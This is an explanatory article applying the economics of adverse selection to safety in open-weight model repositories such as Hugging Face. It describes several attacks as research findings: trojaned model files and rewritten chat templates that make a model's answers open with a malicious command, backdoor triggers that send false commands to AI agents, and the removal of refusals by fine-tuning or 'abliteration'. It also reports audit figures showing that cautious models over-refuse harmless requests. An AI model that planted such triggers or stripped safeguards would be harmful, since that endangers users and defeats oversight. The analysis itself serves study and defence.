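# Adverse selection and safety certification in open-weight model repositories

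## Open-weight repositories and what downloaders cannot see

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most people who want one go to a repository, a website that hosts models from many parties. Hugging Face runs the largest, and anyone with an account there can publish a model. A downloader gets the model's files, a description page, and counts of downloads and likes. Downloaders can use these to judge the model's purpose fairly well, but its safety only poorly.

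The uploader who published a model may know much more about it than the people who download it. Economists call this information asymmetry, which means that one side of an exchange knows something important to the other side that the other side cannot easily find out. In 1970, George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show that information asymmetry can drive good products out of a market. Whether it could also drive out safe models depends on what there is to know about a model and who knows it.

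### From the developer to a laptop

A language model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text well. Running the model means multiplying the input by those numbers, layer after layer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters can look at all of them, but will learn almost nothing by doing so. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) contrasts this with open-source software, where a careful reader of the code can work out roughly how its makers built it.

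Before release, the company trains the model further to follow instructions and decline some harmful requests. It then uploads the weights with a few small files. These include the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments (tokens) the model processes, and the chat template, a short script that wraps each message in the markers used in training. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the site stores all of these in a version-controlled folder, so the owner can change a file later and the site keeps a history.

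Visitors see the folder as a model page, whose main text is a model card written by the uploader. The card should cover the model's limits and biases, but most cards do not. Choksi and colleagues cite a count by Pepe and colleagues in which 14% of models declared their training data, 18% documented possible biases and 31% specified a licence. Even a full card proves little. In spring 2026, somebody copied the card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter nearly word for word onto another page, which delivered data-stealing software to Windows users, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026).

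Suppose a small firm takes the model and wants it to answer questions from dental patients. The firm can fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of its own examples, which may change any of the 8 billion weights. Alternatively, it can train an adapter, which has far fewer numbers to adjust. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common kind, the firm leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16 (the width of B and the height of A), the two thin matrices together hold 131,072, under 1% as many. The firm can publish the adapter as a small separate file. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) describes how users of Civitai, a repository for image models, tailor models to their tastes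 in this way. Uploaders can also merge models, which requires no training. In the simplest form, an uploader takes two models of the same shape, averages their weights number by number and publishes the result.

The dental model still takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and many laptops don't have that much memory free. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, studied 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face and found that such limits push users towards quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights. A third party splits the weights into small blocks, stores one scale *s* per block, and replaces each weight *w* with a small whole number *q* such that *s* × *q* is close to *w*. With 4 bits for each *q*, the model shrinks to a little over 4 gigabytes. GGUF, a popular format for such copies, packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file.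 A student downloads the file and chats with the model in a free program such as Ollama or LM Studio.

The student is running a model that its original developer has probably never seen. This is common. Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of figures that Hugging Face released in August. The developer ran any safety tests on the original weights. Later versions are derivatives, models made from another model, and the test results apply to them only if the changes made along the way did not affect the tested behaviour.

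### How many models, and whose

Hugging Face had 2.43 million public model pages in January 2026 and 2.96 million in August, according to The AI Wire's summary, and Hugging Face's documentation now gives a figure above 3 million. The other repositories are much smaller. Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started ModelScope in 2022. *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives ModelScope's own figures of over 170,000 models and 25 million users. Wagner and Cetinić's dataset for Civitai contains more than 230,000 models.

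Companies no longer dominate the supply. Choksi and colleagues counted 247,838 authors behind 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face in December 2024, an average of about four and a half each. Hugging Face (2026), using figures from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models, reported that industry's share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%. Many of these independent developers quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models.

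New derivatives appear too quickly for anyone to examine them all carefully. The August report, which Constellation Research quotes, puts the rate at 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Even the total is uncertain. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The two counts may cover different sites. But Hugging Face's own spring figure rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 once it included every model tagged as Qwen, so whether a model counts as a Qwen derivative depends a good deal on which labels one trusts.

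In the August figures, 1.5% of model pages accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Most models therefore have few earlier users whose experience could guide a new downloader.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Somebody who asks whether the student's file is safe may be asking any of four things, and the answers can come apart.

The most obvious thing downloaders cannot see is whether a model's files will harm the computer that loads them. Many models come in a format called pickle. Loading a pickle file runs instructions stored inside it, which can include arbitrary Python code. Researchers at the security firm ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that used this to give an outsider control of the machine. The site's scanner had missed both, and they had apparently been there for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious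 ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

GGUF avoids that danger, but attackers have exploited it in another way. *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃, 2026), an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, described a scan of over 3.27 million public Hugging Face pages by the security group Malspark, which found five harmful ones. On two of them, the attacker had appended a Windows program to the model file, past the point where model software stops reading. The attacker then rewrote the chat template so that every answer opened with a command. A user who pasted the command into a terminal would unpack and start the hidden program. Otherwise, the model chatted normally. The files were clean at first, and the attacker changed the template on 26 November, once enough people had downloaded them.

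An uploader who plants malicious content in a model file knows it is there. The downloader can often detect it within minutes using Malspark's free tool, which inspects the beginning and end of a file remotely without downloading the gigabytes in between. A scanner can miss new attack techniques, and a clean result applies only to the version it examined.

The uploader may know no more than the downloader about whether a model refuses harmful requests. The original developer has probably tested for this, but the dental firm may have no idea. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe before. Some uploaders remove refusals on purpose and advertise the fact. A downloader can test for refusals at home. On a laptop that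 produces 20 tokens a second, 400 harmful requests with answers of 300 tokens each take 100 minutes. Judging the answers takes longer and requires somebody who can recognise a dangerous one. A good result covers only the kinds of requests the tester tried, and a cunningly worded prompt may still get through.

It is harder to tell whether the model has hidden behaviour, usually a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves well until the input contains a particular trigger, and then does something else, such as writing insecure code. Whoever planted the backdoor knows about it, but everyone further down the chain may pass it on in good faith. Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification make it easier for a single actor to slip one in. Searching for the trigger by trying random inputs is impractical. A trigger of five tokens, from a vocabulary of 150,000, can take about 7.6 ×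 10²⁵ forms, and at a thousand attempts a second the search would last over two million billion years. Specialists can do better by examining the weights and the model's internal activity, but this takes skill and computing time, and finding nothing does not prove that the model has no backdoor. The other three pages in Malspark's scan worked much like a backdoor, since certain words in the conversation set off a false command to an AI agent (a program that lets a model operate the computer). A person could read that trigger because the attackers had put it in the chat template, which is text, but could not have seen it in the weights.

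The remaining question is whether someone could easily use the model for serious harm, such as work on a biological weapon. The model's refusals offer little protection, because anyone who holds the weights can switch off external filters and fine-tune the refusals away. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make removing them onerous. The risk then depends on how much dangerous knowledge the model absorbed and how much effort it takes to extract that knowledge or add to it. The developer knows what it removed from the training data, but may not know how well the removal worked. In some experiments that Casper and colleagues review, such filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, while in another, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, it was ineffective.

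To find out how harmful a model could be made, a downloader would have to run a research project, fine-tuning the model for harm and finding experts to grade the results. Developers also cannot recall a flawed model once people have downloaded it. When an update to GPT-4o proved excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month, because each copy remains until its owner deletes it.

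### When the downloader learns the truth

Uploaders do not always know more about a model's safety than downloaders do. When they do know more, the danger is adverse selection, in which good products leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. A firm that spends two months making its dental model refuse reliably may get no more downloads than a careless rival, and eventually stop publishing. When uploaders do not know because they never checked, the problem is moral hazard, in which a party takes too little care because others cannot see or do not reward its effort. Someone who quantizes forty models in a weekend and tests none of them is not concealing anything, so getting uploaders to disclose what they know would not solve this problem.

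How bad either problem becomes depends on when, if ever, the downloader discovers the truth. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect beforehand (the colour of a coat), from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns only by using them (a restaurant meal). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still does not know whether the old part needed replacing.

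The same model can fall into different classes for different people, depending on their tools and their budget.

| Meaning of "safe" | For the student with the laptop | For a specialist with time and money |
|---|---|---|
| The files do not attack the computer | Search with a scanner; without one, often credence, because a trojan can work unseen | Search |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Experience | Search, for the kinds of request in the test |
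| The model has no hidden behaviour | Credence, unless the trigger turns up and the user notices | Still largely credence: finding a backdoor settles the matter, failing to find one does not |
| Nobody can easily turn the model to serious harm | Credence | Search, at high cost and only for the attacks tried |

Refusal is an unusual experience good. People learn the quality of an experience good by using it, but most users of a model never send it a harmful request, so they never learn how it would respond. They also learn little about refusals from one another's forum posts. Liu and colleagues sorted threads about 38 much-discussed models and found 137 that touched on access and licensing and 4 on bias or moderation. The gap does not show that users are indifferent to safety, because people mostly go to such forums for help with something that will not run.

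Even a perfectly informed student choosing a model to download would have little selfish reason to prefer one that is harder to misuse. The student suffers if the file contains a trojan, and may well suffer if the model has a backdoor. But if a stranger fine-tunes the same model to help plan an attack, the victims are likely to be people who never downloaded it.

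## How hidden safety can drive safe models out

After a few months with a car, its owner has a good idea whether it is sound, but a prospective buyer does not. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this difference could drive good cars out of a market, and in the worst case all cars, even when buyers value every car more highly than its owner does.

A buyer who cannot tell a good car from a lemon (American slang for a defective one) will pay the same for either. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons. Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, but he thought the comparison incomplete because only the seller of a used car knows its quality. People who spend their worn coins and hoard the sound ones can tell the two apart, and presumably the shopkeeper can too.

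### Why every price fails in Akerlof's market

In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times its quality to a buyer. If both sides could see the quality and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold. The average quality is 1, so the average gain per sale would be 0.5.

Now suppose that only owners know the quality. At a price *p*, an owner sells if the car is worth *p* or less to him, so the cars for sale range in quality from 0 to *p*, with an average of *p*/2. Buyers value a car of average quality at 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*. That is less than the price, so they don't buy.

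No price above zero produces any trade. At a price of 1, buyers value the cars on offer at 0.75 on average. If the price drops to 0.75, owners who value their cars at between 0.75 and 1 withdraw, and buyers value the rest at only 0.5625 on average. At a price of 2, every owner will sell, but buyers value the average car at 1.5.

This complete collapse depends on the numbers Akerlof chose. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (Zhang, Zhou and Sun, 2026) models the process as a series of rounds. In each round, buyers offer some multiple of the average quality, and owners whose cars are worth more than the offer leave. When quality can be as low as zero, buyers must offer more than twice the average to be sure of preventing collapse, but Akerlof's buyers offer only 1.5 times. A minimum quality above zero changes the result. If the worst car in Akerlof's market had quality 0.2 instead of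 0, the market would settle, by the paper's formula, at an average quality of 0.2/(2 − 1.5) = 0.4. Buyers would then pay 0.6, and about 22% of the cars would still sell.

### From a price to adoption

Downloads on a repository are free, so there is no price to fall, but uploaders still gain when other people adopt their models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) reports interviews with people from 14 open language-model projects, who mentioned recognition from peers and the market, careers, recruitment and the chance to build a circle of firms around their model. The paper also covers motives that have little to do with reward, such as a wish to serve neglected languages. Outsiders improve models too. An interviewee from the research institute Ai2 said an outside paper on tokens that make models fail in strange ways had started a line of work that improved Ai2's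 own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists having more people test a model for weaknesses as a benefit of open release.

A downloader who doubts that a model is safe is less likely to adopt it, so its uploader benefits less from sharing it. A chain of dental clinics, for example, might try the model for an afternoon and then build its booking system on something else, leaving the uploader with one download and no customer. Adoption therefore plays the role that price plays in Akerlof's analysis. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024) already examined whether adverse selection can occur without an ordinary sale, among people who pool data of hidden quality to train a shared model.

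Uploading a model also differs from selling a car because the uploader still has the model but can no longer be its only supplier. The alternative is to keep the weights private and charge people to use the model on the uploader's own servers. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that this controlled access also lets the provider monitor use and withdraw the model later.

An uploader cannot withdraw a model from a repository as completely as an owner can take a car off the market. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that downloaded copies stay in circulation and their holders can pass them on. An uploader of safe models therefore leaves by keeping its next model closed.

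The share of safe models in a repository falls slowly because safe models already published remain available. Suppose a repository holds 1,000 models, half of them safe, and every safe uploader then stops publishing while the others add 500 unsafe models a year. A third of the models are still safe after one year and a quarter after two. Anyone who uses these shares to estimate whether a new model is safe will be too optimistic, since all the new models are unsafe.

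### The dental firm and its careless rival

For example, if everyone knew that the dental model was safe, adoption would be worth 100 to the firm that spent two months making it refuse harmful requests reliably. This value combines customers, reputation and outside improvements in a single unit. Adoption of a model known to be unsafe would still be worth 40 to its uploader, because some people only want to experiment and don't much care about safety.

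The firm could instead earn 75 by keeping the model closed and selling access to dental practices, which test a service before they sign a contract. A careless rival's model would do badly in those tests, so the rival could earn less than 40 that way. These figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

If downloaders could see how safe each model is, the firm and the rival would both publish openly. The firm would get 100 instead of 75, and the rival would get 40 instead of a smaller amount.

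If they cannot see it, they have to treat all unmarked models alike, meaning models that carry no believable evidence of safety either way. When a share *s* of these is safe, an unmarked model brings its uploader

100*s* + 40(1 − *s*) = 40 + 60*s*.

With half the models safe, downloaders value an unmarked model at 70. The rival earns 30 more than his model is worth. The firm earns 5 less than it would from a closed service, so it keeps its next model closed, and other safe uploaders do the same. Once downloaders realise that only unsafe models are arriving, the value of an unmarked model falls to 40. The rival keeps publishing, but he now earns only what he would have earned if downloaders could see his model's quality. The firm earns 25 less than it would have if quality were visible, and downloaders lose a safe model they would have liked to use. Akerlof included this kind of loss in the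 cost of dishonesty, which covers the honest business that disappears as well as the harm to cheated buyers.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the general rule for a market with two levels of quality. Sellers of the better product leave when they value it at more than the average value to buyers. Here safe uploaders value their models at 75, so they stay only if the average value to buyers, 40 + 60*s*, is at least 75. This requires *s* to be at least 35/60, or 58.3%.

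Safe uploaders may leave even when their share is above 58.3%. Suppose that 70% of uploaders have safe models. If all uploaders publish, an unmarked model is worth 82, which is enough to make publishing worthwhile for the safe ones. But if downloaders believe that anybody with a safe model keeps it closed, they will value every open model at 40, as if it were unsafe. Safe uploaders will then stay away, making the belief correct. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) constructs a market with this property. Owners in this market know only whether their item belongs to the worst slice of the range. Buyers assume that anyone willing to sell has an item from that slice and pay accordingly, so all the other owners refuse to sell. The same market also has outcomes with far more trade, so the buyers' pessimism is self-fulfilling.

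In a car market with such beliefs, a confident dealer could break the deadlock by offering 76 for any car. That price would attract the good cars, and the cars he bought would be worth 82 on average. This is harder on a repository, because adoption depends on thousands of separate decisions and an ordinary downloader cannot make open release worth 76 to anyone.

The rival could also improve his model, but he would get almost nothing for it. If one of 1,000 uploaders makes an unsafe model safe, the safe share rises by a tenth of a percentage point and every unmarked model becomes worth 0.06 more. The total gain is 60, of which the uploader who did the work receives only 0.06. Akerlof likewise argued that in any market where buyers judge quality by a group average, most of the return on good quality goes to the group. Hidden safety therefore discourages careful work even among uploaders who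 never consider leaving.

### What the result depends on

The firm's departure follows from four premises:

1. Uploaders know more than downloaders about whether their models are safe.
2. Downloaders reward safety, so that a model they know to be safe brings its uploader more than one they know to be unsafe.
3. Safe uploaders have an alternative worth more to them than an unmarked open release.
4. Safe uploaders have no credible signal, that is, no costly act that would pay for them and not for unsafe uploaders.

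Each of these can fail, and the consequences differ.

Suppose the firm never tested its model and knows no more about its safety than anyone else. Keeping the model closed is worth 75 if it is safe and less than 40 if it isn't, so with an even chance of each, the average is below 57.5. An unmarked open release brings 70, so the firm publishes. Akerlof noted that trade in his market also works normally when buyers and sellers have the same estimate of each car's quality. Likewise, if someone quantizes forty models in a weekend without testing them, the models may be unsafe without driving anyone out through adverse selection.

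If downloaders do not care about safety, every model is worth the same to its uploader, say 70. The firm still prefers its closed service, which is worth 75 to it, and a safety certificate would not bring it back to the repository because downloaders would ignore it. Where downloaders want a model without refusals, a reputation for safety would reduce adoption. Downloaders probably reward safety most when it means that a file will not attack their own computers, and least when it means that a model resists misuse by strangers, since they bear little of that harm.

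The formula 40 + 60*s* also assumes that downloaders respond in proportion to the true share of safe models. Cautious downloaders would give an unmarked model less than the average, which would make safe uploaders leave sooner. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use AI systems whose accuracy is hidden. Participants reacted to the number of bad systems, but they relied on AI too little when there were few bad systems and too much when there were many. If people treat safety similarly, safe uploaders may leave a fairly good repository too early and a bad one too late.

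The premise about alternatives is true of companies with something to sell, but a student who fine-tunes models for fun may have no customers and want none, and will publish whether the reward is 100 or 40. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025) mentions the opposite case, favourable selection, in which the sellers with the best products are the keenest to trade. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, an interviewee from the National Library of Norway said that the library releases whatever it is allowed to, because the government funds its work. If publicly funded developers like the library also test their models more thoroughly than companies do, a fall in the rewards of open publishing would drive out the less careful uploaders first.

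The firm would stay on the repository if it could signal safety with a proof that cost it less than 25 and that the rival could not profitably obtain. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chain stores and licences among the institutions that counteract hidden quality in ordinary markets, but few people who give a model away will guarantee it.

### Why some safe uploaders stay

The running example gives every safe uploader the same alternative, so they all leave together. In practice, a company with a sales team can earn a lot from a closed model, a two-person start-up less, and a hobbyist nothing.

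Suppose there are 1,000 uploaders, 500 with safe models and 500 with unsafe ones, and that what the safe uploaders could earn elsewhere is spread evenly from 0 to 100. At first everyone publishes, and an unmarked model is worth 70. In the next round, the 150 safe uploaders who could earn more than 70 elsewhere keep their models closed. That leaves 350 safe models among 850, and the value falls to 64.7. A few more safe uploaders then leave, but each round removes fewer than the one before. The table compares this with a second case, in which safe uploaders could earn from 50 to 100 elsewhere. All the unsafe uploaders keep publishing in both cases.

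| Round | Safe uploaders publishing (alternatives 0 to 100) | Value of an unmarked model | Safe uploaders publishing (alternatives 50 to 100) | Value of an unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 70.0 | 500 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 350 | 64.7 | 200 | 57.1 |
| 3 | 324 | 63.6 | 71 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 318 | 63.3 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Eventually | 316 | 63.2 | 0 | 40.0 |

If downloaders could see safety, all 500 safe uploaders would publish in either case, since none has an alternative worth more than 100. When safety is hidden, 184 of them leave if the alternatives start at 0, and all of them leave if the alternatives start at 50. Variety in the alternatives alone is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. The number of safe uploaders with poor alternatives matters most. An unmarked model is always worth at least 40 to its uploader, so a safe uploader who could earn less than 40 elsewhere never leaves.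 There are 200 such uploaders when the alternatives start at 0 and none when they start at 50.

Open repositories surely have many safe uploaders with no lucrative alternative. Independent developers now account for a larger share of Hugging Face's downloads than industry does, and many of them have no product to sell. It is very unlikely that every safe uploader has a lucrative alternative, so partial exit is much more likely than collapse.

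In ordinary markets, hidden quality can stop some sales or all of them. *Bailout Stigma* (2020), on firms that sell assets of hidden quality, distinguishes a partial freeze, in which only firms with assets up to a certain quality sell, from a full freeze, in which none do. Durvasula and Roughgarden give an example in which an item is equally likely to be of quality 1 or 2, only the seller knows which, and buyers and sellers differ in how much they care about quality. Some owners of good items care little about quality, so they will sell at a fairly low price. In the outcome Durvasula and Roughgarden calculate, trade achieves two thirds of the gains possible if every worthwhile sale took place.

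Even a partial exit can do disproportionate damage. The uploaders who leave first are those with the best alternatives, and they may well be companies that can afford specialist testers and could lose contracts over an unsafe model. If so, the repository loses its most thoroughly tested new models and keeps those of safe uploaders with smaller budgets. The loss would be hard to notice because models that were never published have no model pages, and the total number of pages can keep rising.

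## Checking whether a real repository has this problem

The dental firm's departure depended on four conditions: uploaders know how safe their models are, downloaders reward safety, safe uploaders have a better alternative, and safe uploaders have no credible way to show that their models are safe. A repository's operator can and should check each condition against data before paying for a remedy, because the right remedy depends on which conditions fail to hold.

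The answers can differ between kinds of safety, and most of the published evidence concerns refusals.

### Whether uploaders know how safe their models are

A repository could pick 100 recent derivatives and ask each uploader, in confidence, to predict what share of 400 harmful requests the model will refuse. A small prize for accuracy would discourage boasting. Experienced downloaders who have seen only the model page would make the same prediction, and then the repository would run the test. If the uploaders miss by 10 percentage points on average and the downloaders by 30, uploaders know something that downloaders can't learn from the pages. If both groups miss by 25, uploaders are about as uninformed as downloaders. At 100 minutes per model, the laptop speed assumed earlier, one machine would need about a week to generate the answers.

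Researchers have mostly studied model cards, which contain little about risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined 64,116 Hugging Face cards with a section on risks and found nothing substantive in about 85% of them. Removing duplicates from the other 9,668 left 2,672, so roughly 7,000 cards repeated a risk statement from another card. A copied statement may be true, especially on a quantized copy of the same model, but it reflects what the first writer knew, not what the later uploader found out.

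Estimates of how many model cards cover safety at all vary widely. *RiskRAG* (2025) cites an analysis of 32,000 cards in which 17% had a section on risks and limitations, rising to 39% among the 100 most downloaded. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found some form of safety evaluation in about 65 of 100 cards, though often a superficial one. The samples and definitions differ, and neither figure measures what uploaders know. A blank section may mean that the uploader is hiding a test result they disliked, or that they never ran a test and have nothing to hide.

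There are better reasons to think that many makers of derivatives don't know how safe their models are. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card whose standard wording limits every result to one release and requires a new evaluation after fine-tuning or merging. An uploader who skips that evaluation can't infer the derivative's safety from the original model's card, because fine-tuning affects safety differently from one public derivative to the next, as Han and Takahashi (2026) found in *Safety Direction Adapter*.

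A quick test can mislead the uploader too. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open-weight models on requests from seven ethical domains, in 4,200 interactions. Mistral Nemo 12B supplied surveillance designs every time but helped with trafficking in only 26.7% of cases. Within a single domain, compliance differed by up to 84.4 percentage points. An uploader who tried a few trafficking requests on Mistral Nemo and saw it refuse most of them would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model was cautious.

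The premise that uploaders know more than downloaders probably holds for companies with a testing team and for people who remove refusals on purpose. But hobbyists who merge or convert other people's models seem to know as little as downloaders do.

### Whether downloaders choose on safety

To measure how much downloaders care about safety, a repository could test 1,000 popular models, show the results on a random half of their pages, and compare adoption between the two halves over the next three months. Less popular models usually get too few downloads for any effect to show. The repository should count distinct accounts rather than raw downloads if it can, because the same user may download a model again for every new device or cloud machine, as Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a survey of models with weakened safeguards.

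*The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with computer science researchers about leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. The researchers trusted their peers most and the company that made the model least. Several waited for others to adopt a new model before trying it, and once they found one that worked, they kept using it in later projects. If downloaders in general behave like this, a safe model that nobody adopts early may never catch up. One participant argued that companies' incentives make their own results unreliable, which suggests a demand for outside examination. But the participants were researchers talking about leaderboards, and a person can want an independent measure of performance without caring about refusals.

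An uploader can write "safe" on any model's card, so the claim helps downloaders only if safe models carry it more often than unsafe ones. A repository can check this by running safety tests on 100 models whose cards claim safety and 100 comparable models whose cards do not. If the models with the claim do much better, downloaders already have a usable signal and may not need a certificate.

*Learning From the Best* (2026) used 31 features to look for what popular Hugging Face models have in common. The documentation features that mattered were those that help people understand a model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. None of the 31 features records whether a model card discusses risks. A keyword search found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in the cards of 12 of 18 popular models, but it did not cover unpopular models, so it can't show whether such sections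 attract users.

User discussions are no more conclusive. Liu and colleagues found four threads on bias or moderation. Two were about biased output and two were about moderation, which users tended to criticise as too strict. But the researchers had excluded models whose discussions were mainly political, such as Perplexity's r1-1776, so they may have missed some arguments about what a model should refuse.

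All this suggests that downloaders seldom put safety first, at least where safety means refusing harmful requests. How much weight they give it is unknown, and measuring that would require something like the experiment with test results.

### Whether careful developers have left

The studies of model cards, discussion threads and modified models all start from what uploaders published, so none of them measures how many developers have stopped releasing open weights. To measure this, a researcher could list the developers that released open weights in 2024, record how thoroughly each one tested its models, and see which kept later models closed. The researcher should compare careful and careless developers with similar commercial prospects, because a company with paying customers has a reason to close its models however safe they are.

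A developer may keep a model closed because downloaders cannot recognise its safety, because it wants to charge for access, or because it fears misuse. Each reason would keep different models out of the repository. If downloaders cannot recognise safety, the safest models are missing, and their developers would release them if they could prove the models were safe. Developers who want to charge for access withhold the models that sell best. Those who fear misuse withhold the most dangerous models, which makes the repository safer. Certifying that these models refuse harmful requests would not bring them back, because fine-tuning can undo the refusals.

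Commercial motives and fear of misuse explain OpenAI's 2025 releases better than hidden quality does. OpenAI sold access to GPT-5 and gave away the weights of gpt-oss. According to an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July for more safety tests. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Its stated worry was misuse by strangers, not whether downloaders would appreciate the model's safety. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations, though Özcan and colleagues allow that they may have tested privately. In this case, the developer that showed its tests still released open weights.

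Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, but people must apply for them. Liu and colleagues found that most of the complaints about access in their sample concerned Llama. One user had waited three days for permission to download Llama 4, a 2025 model, when approval normally took under two hours. Another suspected that Meta had turned him down for his name or for calling himself an independent researcher. Such screening could serve a legal, commercial or safety purpose, and the complaints are not enough to tell which. Sokhansanj points out that copies hosted by third parties do not necessarily require approval, so screening offers limited protection against misuse. Screening also does not count as exit, because the weights are still available. If a company with Meta's history of open releases keeps a flagship model closed, any of the three motives could explain it, so the decision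 alone proves little.

Fear of misuse has changed how developers handle their strongest models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. These protections included real-time monitoring, which a developer cannot apply to a model running on somebody else's computer. A company that relies on monitoring therefore has a reason to withhold its model's weights even if every downloader would believe its safety claims.

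A company's stated reason for ending open releases is weak evidence of its motives, because concern about misuse sounds better than wanting to charge for the model. Stronger evidence would be a developer that returned to open release after a repository introduced a trustworthy safety label. Until someone finds such cases, the claim that developers leave because users can't tell which models are safe remains a prediction of the theory.

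### When nothing is hidden

A more basic objection to applying Akerlof's argument here is that the owner of a lemon conceals its defects, whereas people who remove a model's refusals usually say so in its name. They call it "uncensored" or "abliterated", the latter meaning that they found the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and edited the weights to suppress it. Downloaders search for those words and get what they wanted. On this view, a safety-stripped model is a different product with its own customers, who would learn nothing new from a certificate and might even use it to avoid models that refuse.

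Many people who look for models that don't refuse requests have legitimate reasons. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, found that the more cautious models also refused harmless requests more often. Models often refused innocent prompts that mentioned prominent racial or religious groups, yet consistently failed to block attacks on disabled people. A novelist or security tester frustrated by pointless refusals may reasonably look for a model without them.

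Sokhansanj's survey shows how openly this trade operates. He searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or cards contained words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "unfiltered", and kept those that generate text. By 9 September 2025, he had found 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts, out of more than 2 million models on the site. These pages had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

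He then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. DeepSeek R1 drafted the requests and he edited them by hand. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgments matched his own on 99.3% of a sample of 300. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, against 19.2% for the unmodified ones. His earlier preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%, and Sokhansanj's two-page notice on the article, from January 2026, is also worth checking for exact figures. The labels are therefore broadly truthful, but compliance is not always harmful. The requests included instructions for making methamphetamine, but also a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which counted as unsafe because of Chinese regulations.

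Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty supplied 85.8%. One account, mradermacher, had published 1,593 of the pages. Sokhansanj suggests that users favour providers with established reputations, as people do when they know what they want and where to get it. Some uploaders also convert models when users ask for them, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

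Open labels can even help safe uploaders. Suppose that 250 of the 500 unsafe models in the original example carry an "uncensored" label. Then 500 of the remaining 750 models are safe, so an unmarked model is worth 40 + 60 × 2/3 = 80 instead of 70, and the dental firm stays. Labels on 143 unsafe models would be enough, because they would raise the safe share of the unmarked models above 58.3%. Uploaders of unsafe models will use the label only if they gain more from people who want such models than they would by leaving their models unmarked.

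The objection is right about models with labels, but it doesn't address models without them. A keyword search finds only uploaders who use the keywords, so Sokhansanj's survey cannot show how many unsafe models lack a warning. One of his test results suggests that a model without a warning can also be unsafe. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one of the five unmodified models, complied with 39% of the unsafe requests, while the other four complied with 18% or fewer. A downloader could not have predicted this from the word "unmodified". Uploaders also won't label a model "uncensored" if they weakened its refusals by accident, and they won't label a backdoor.

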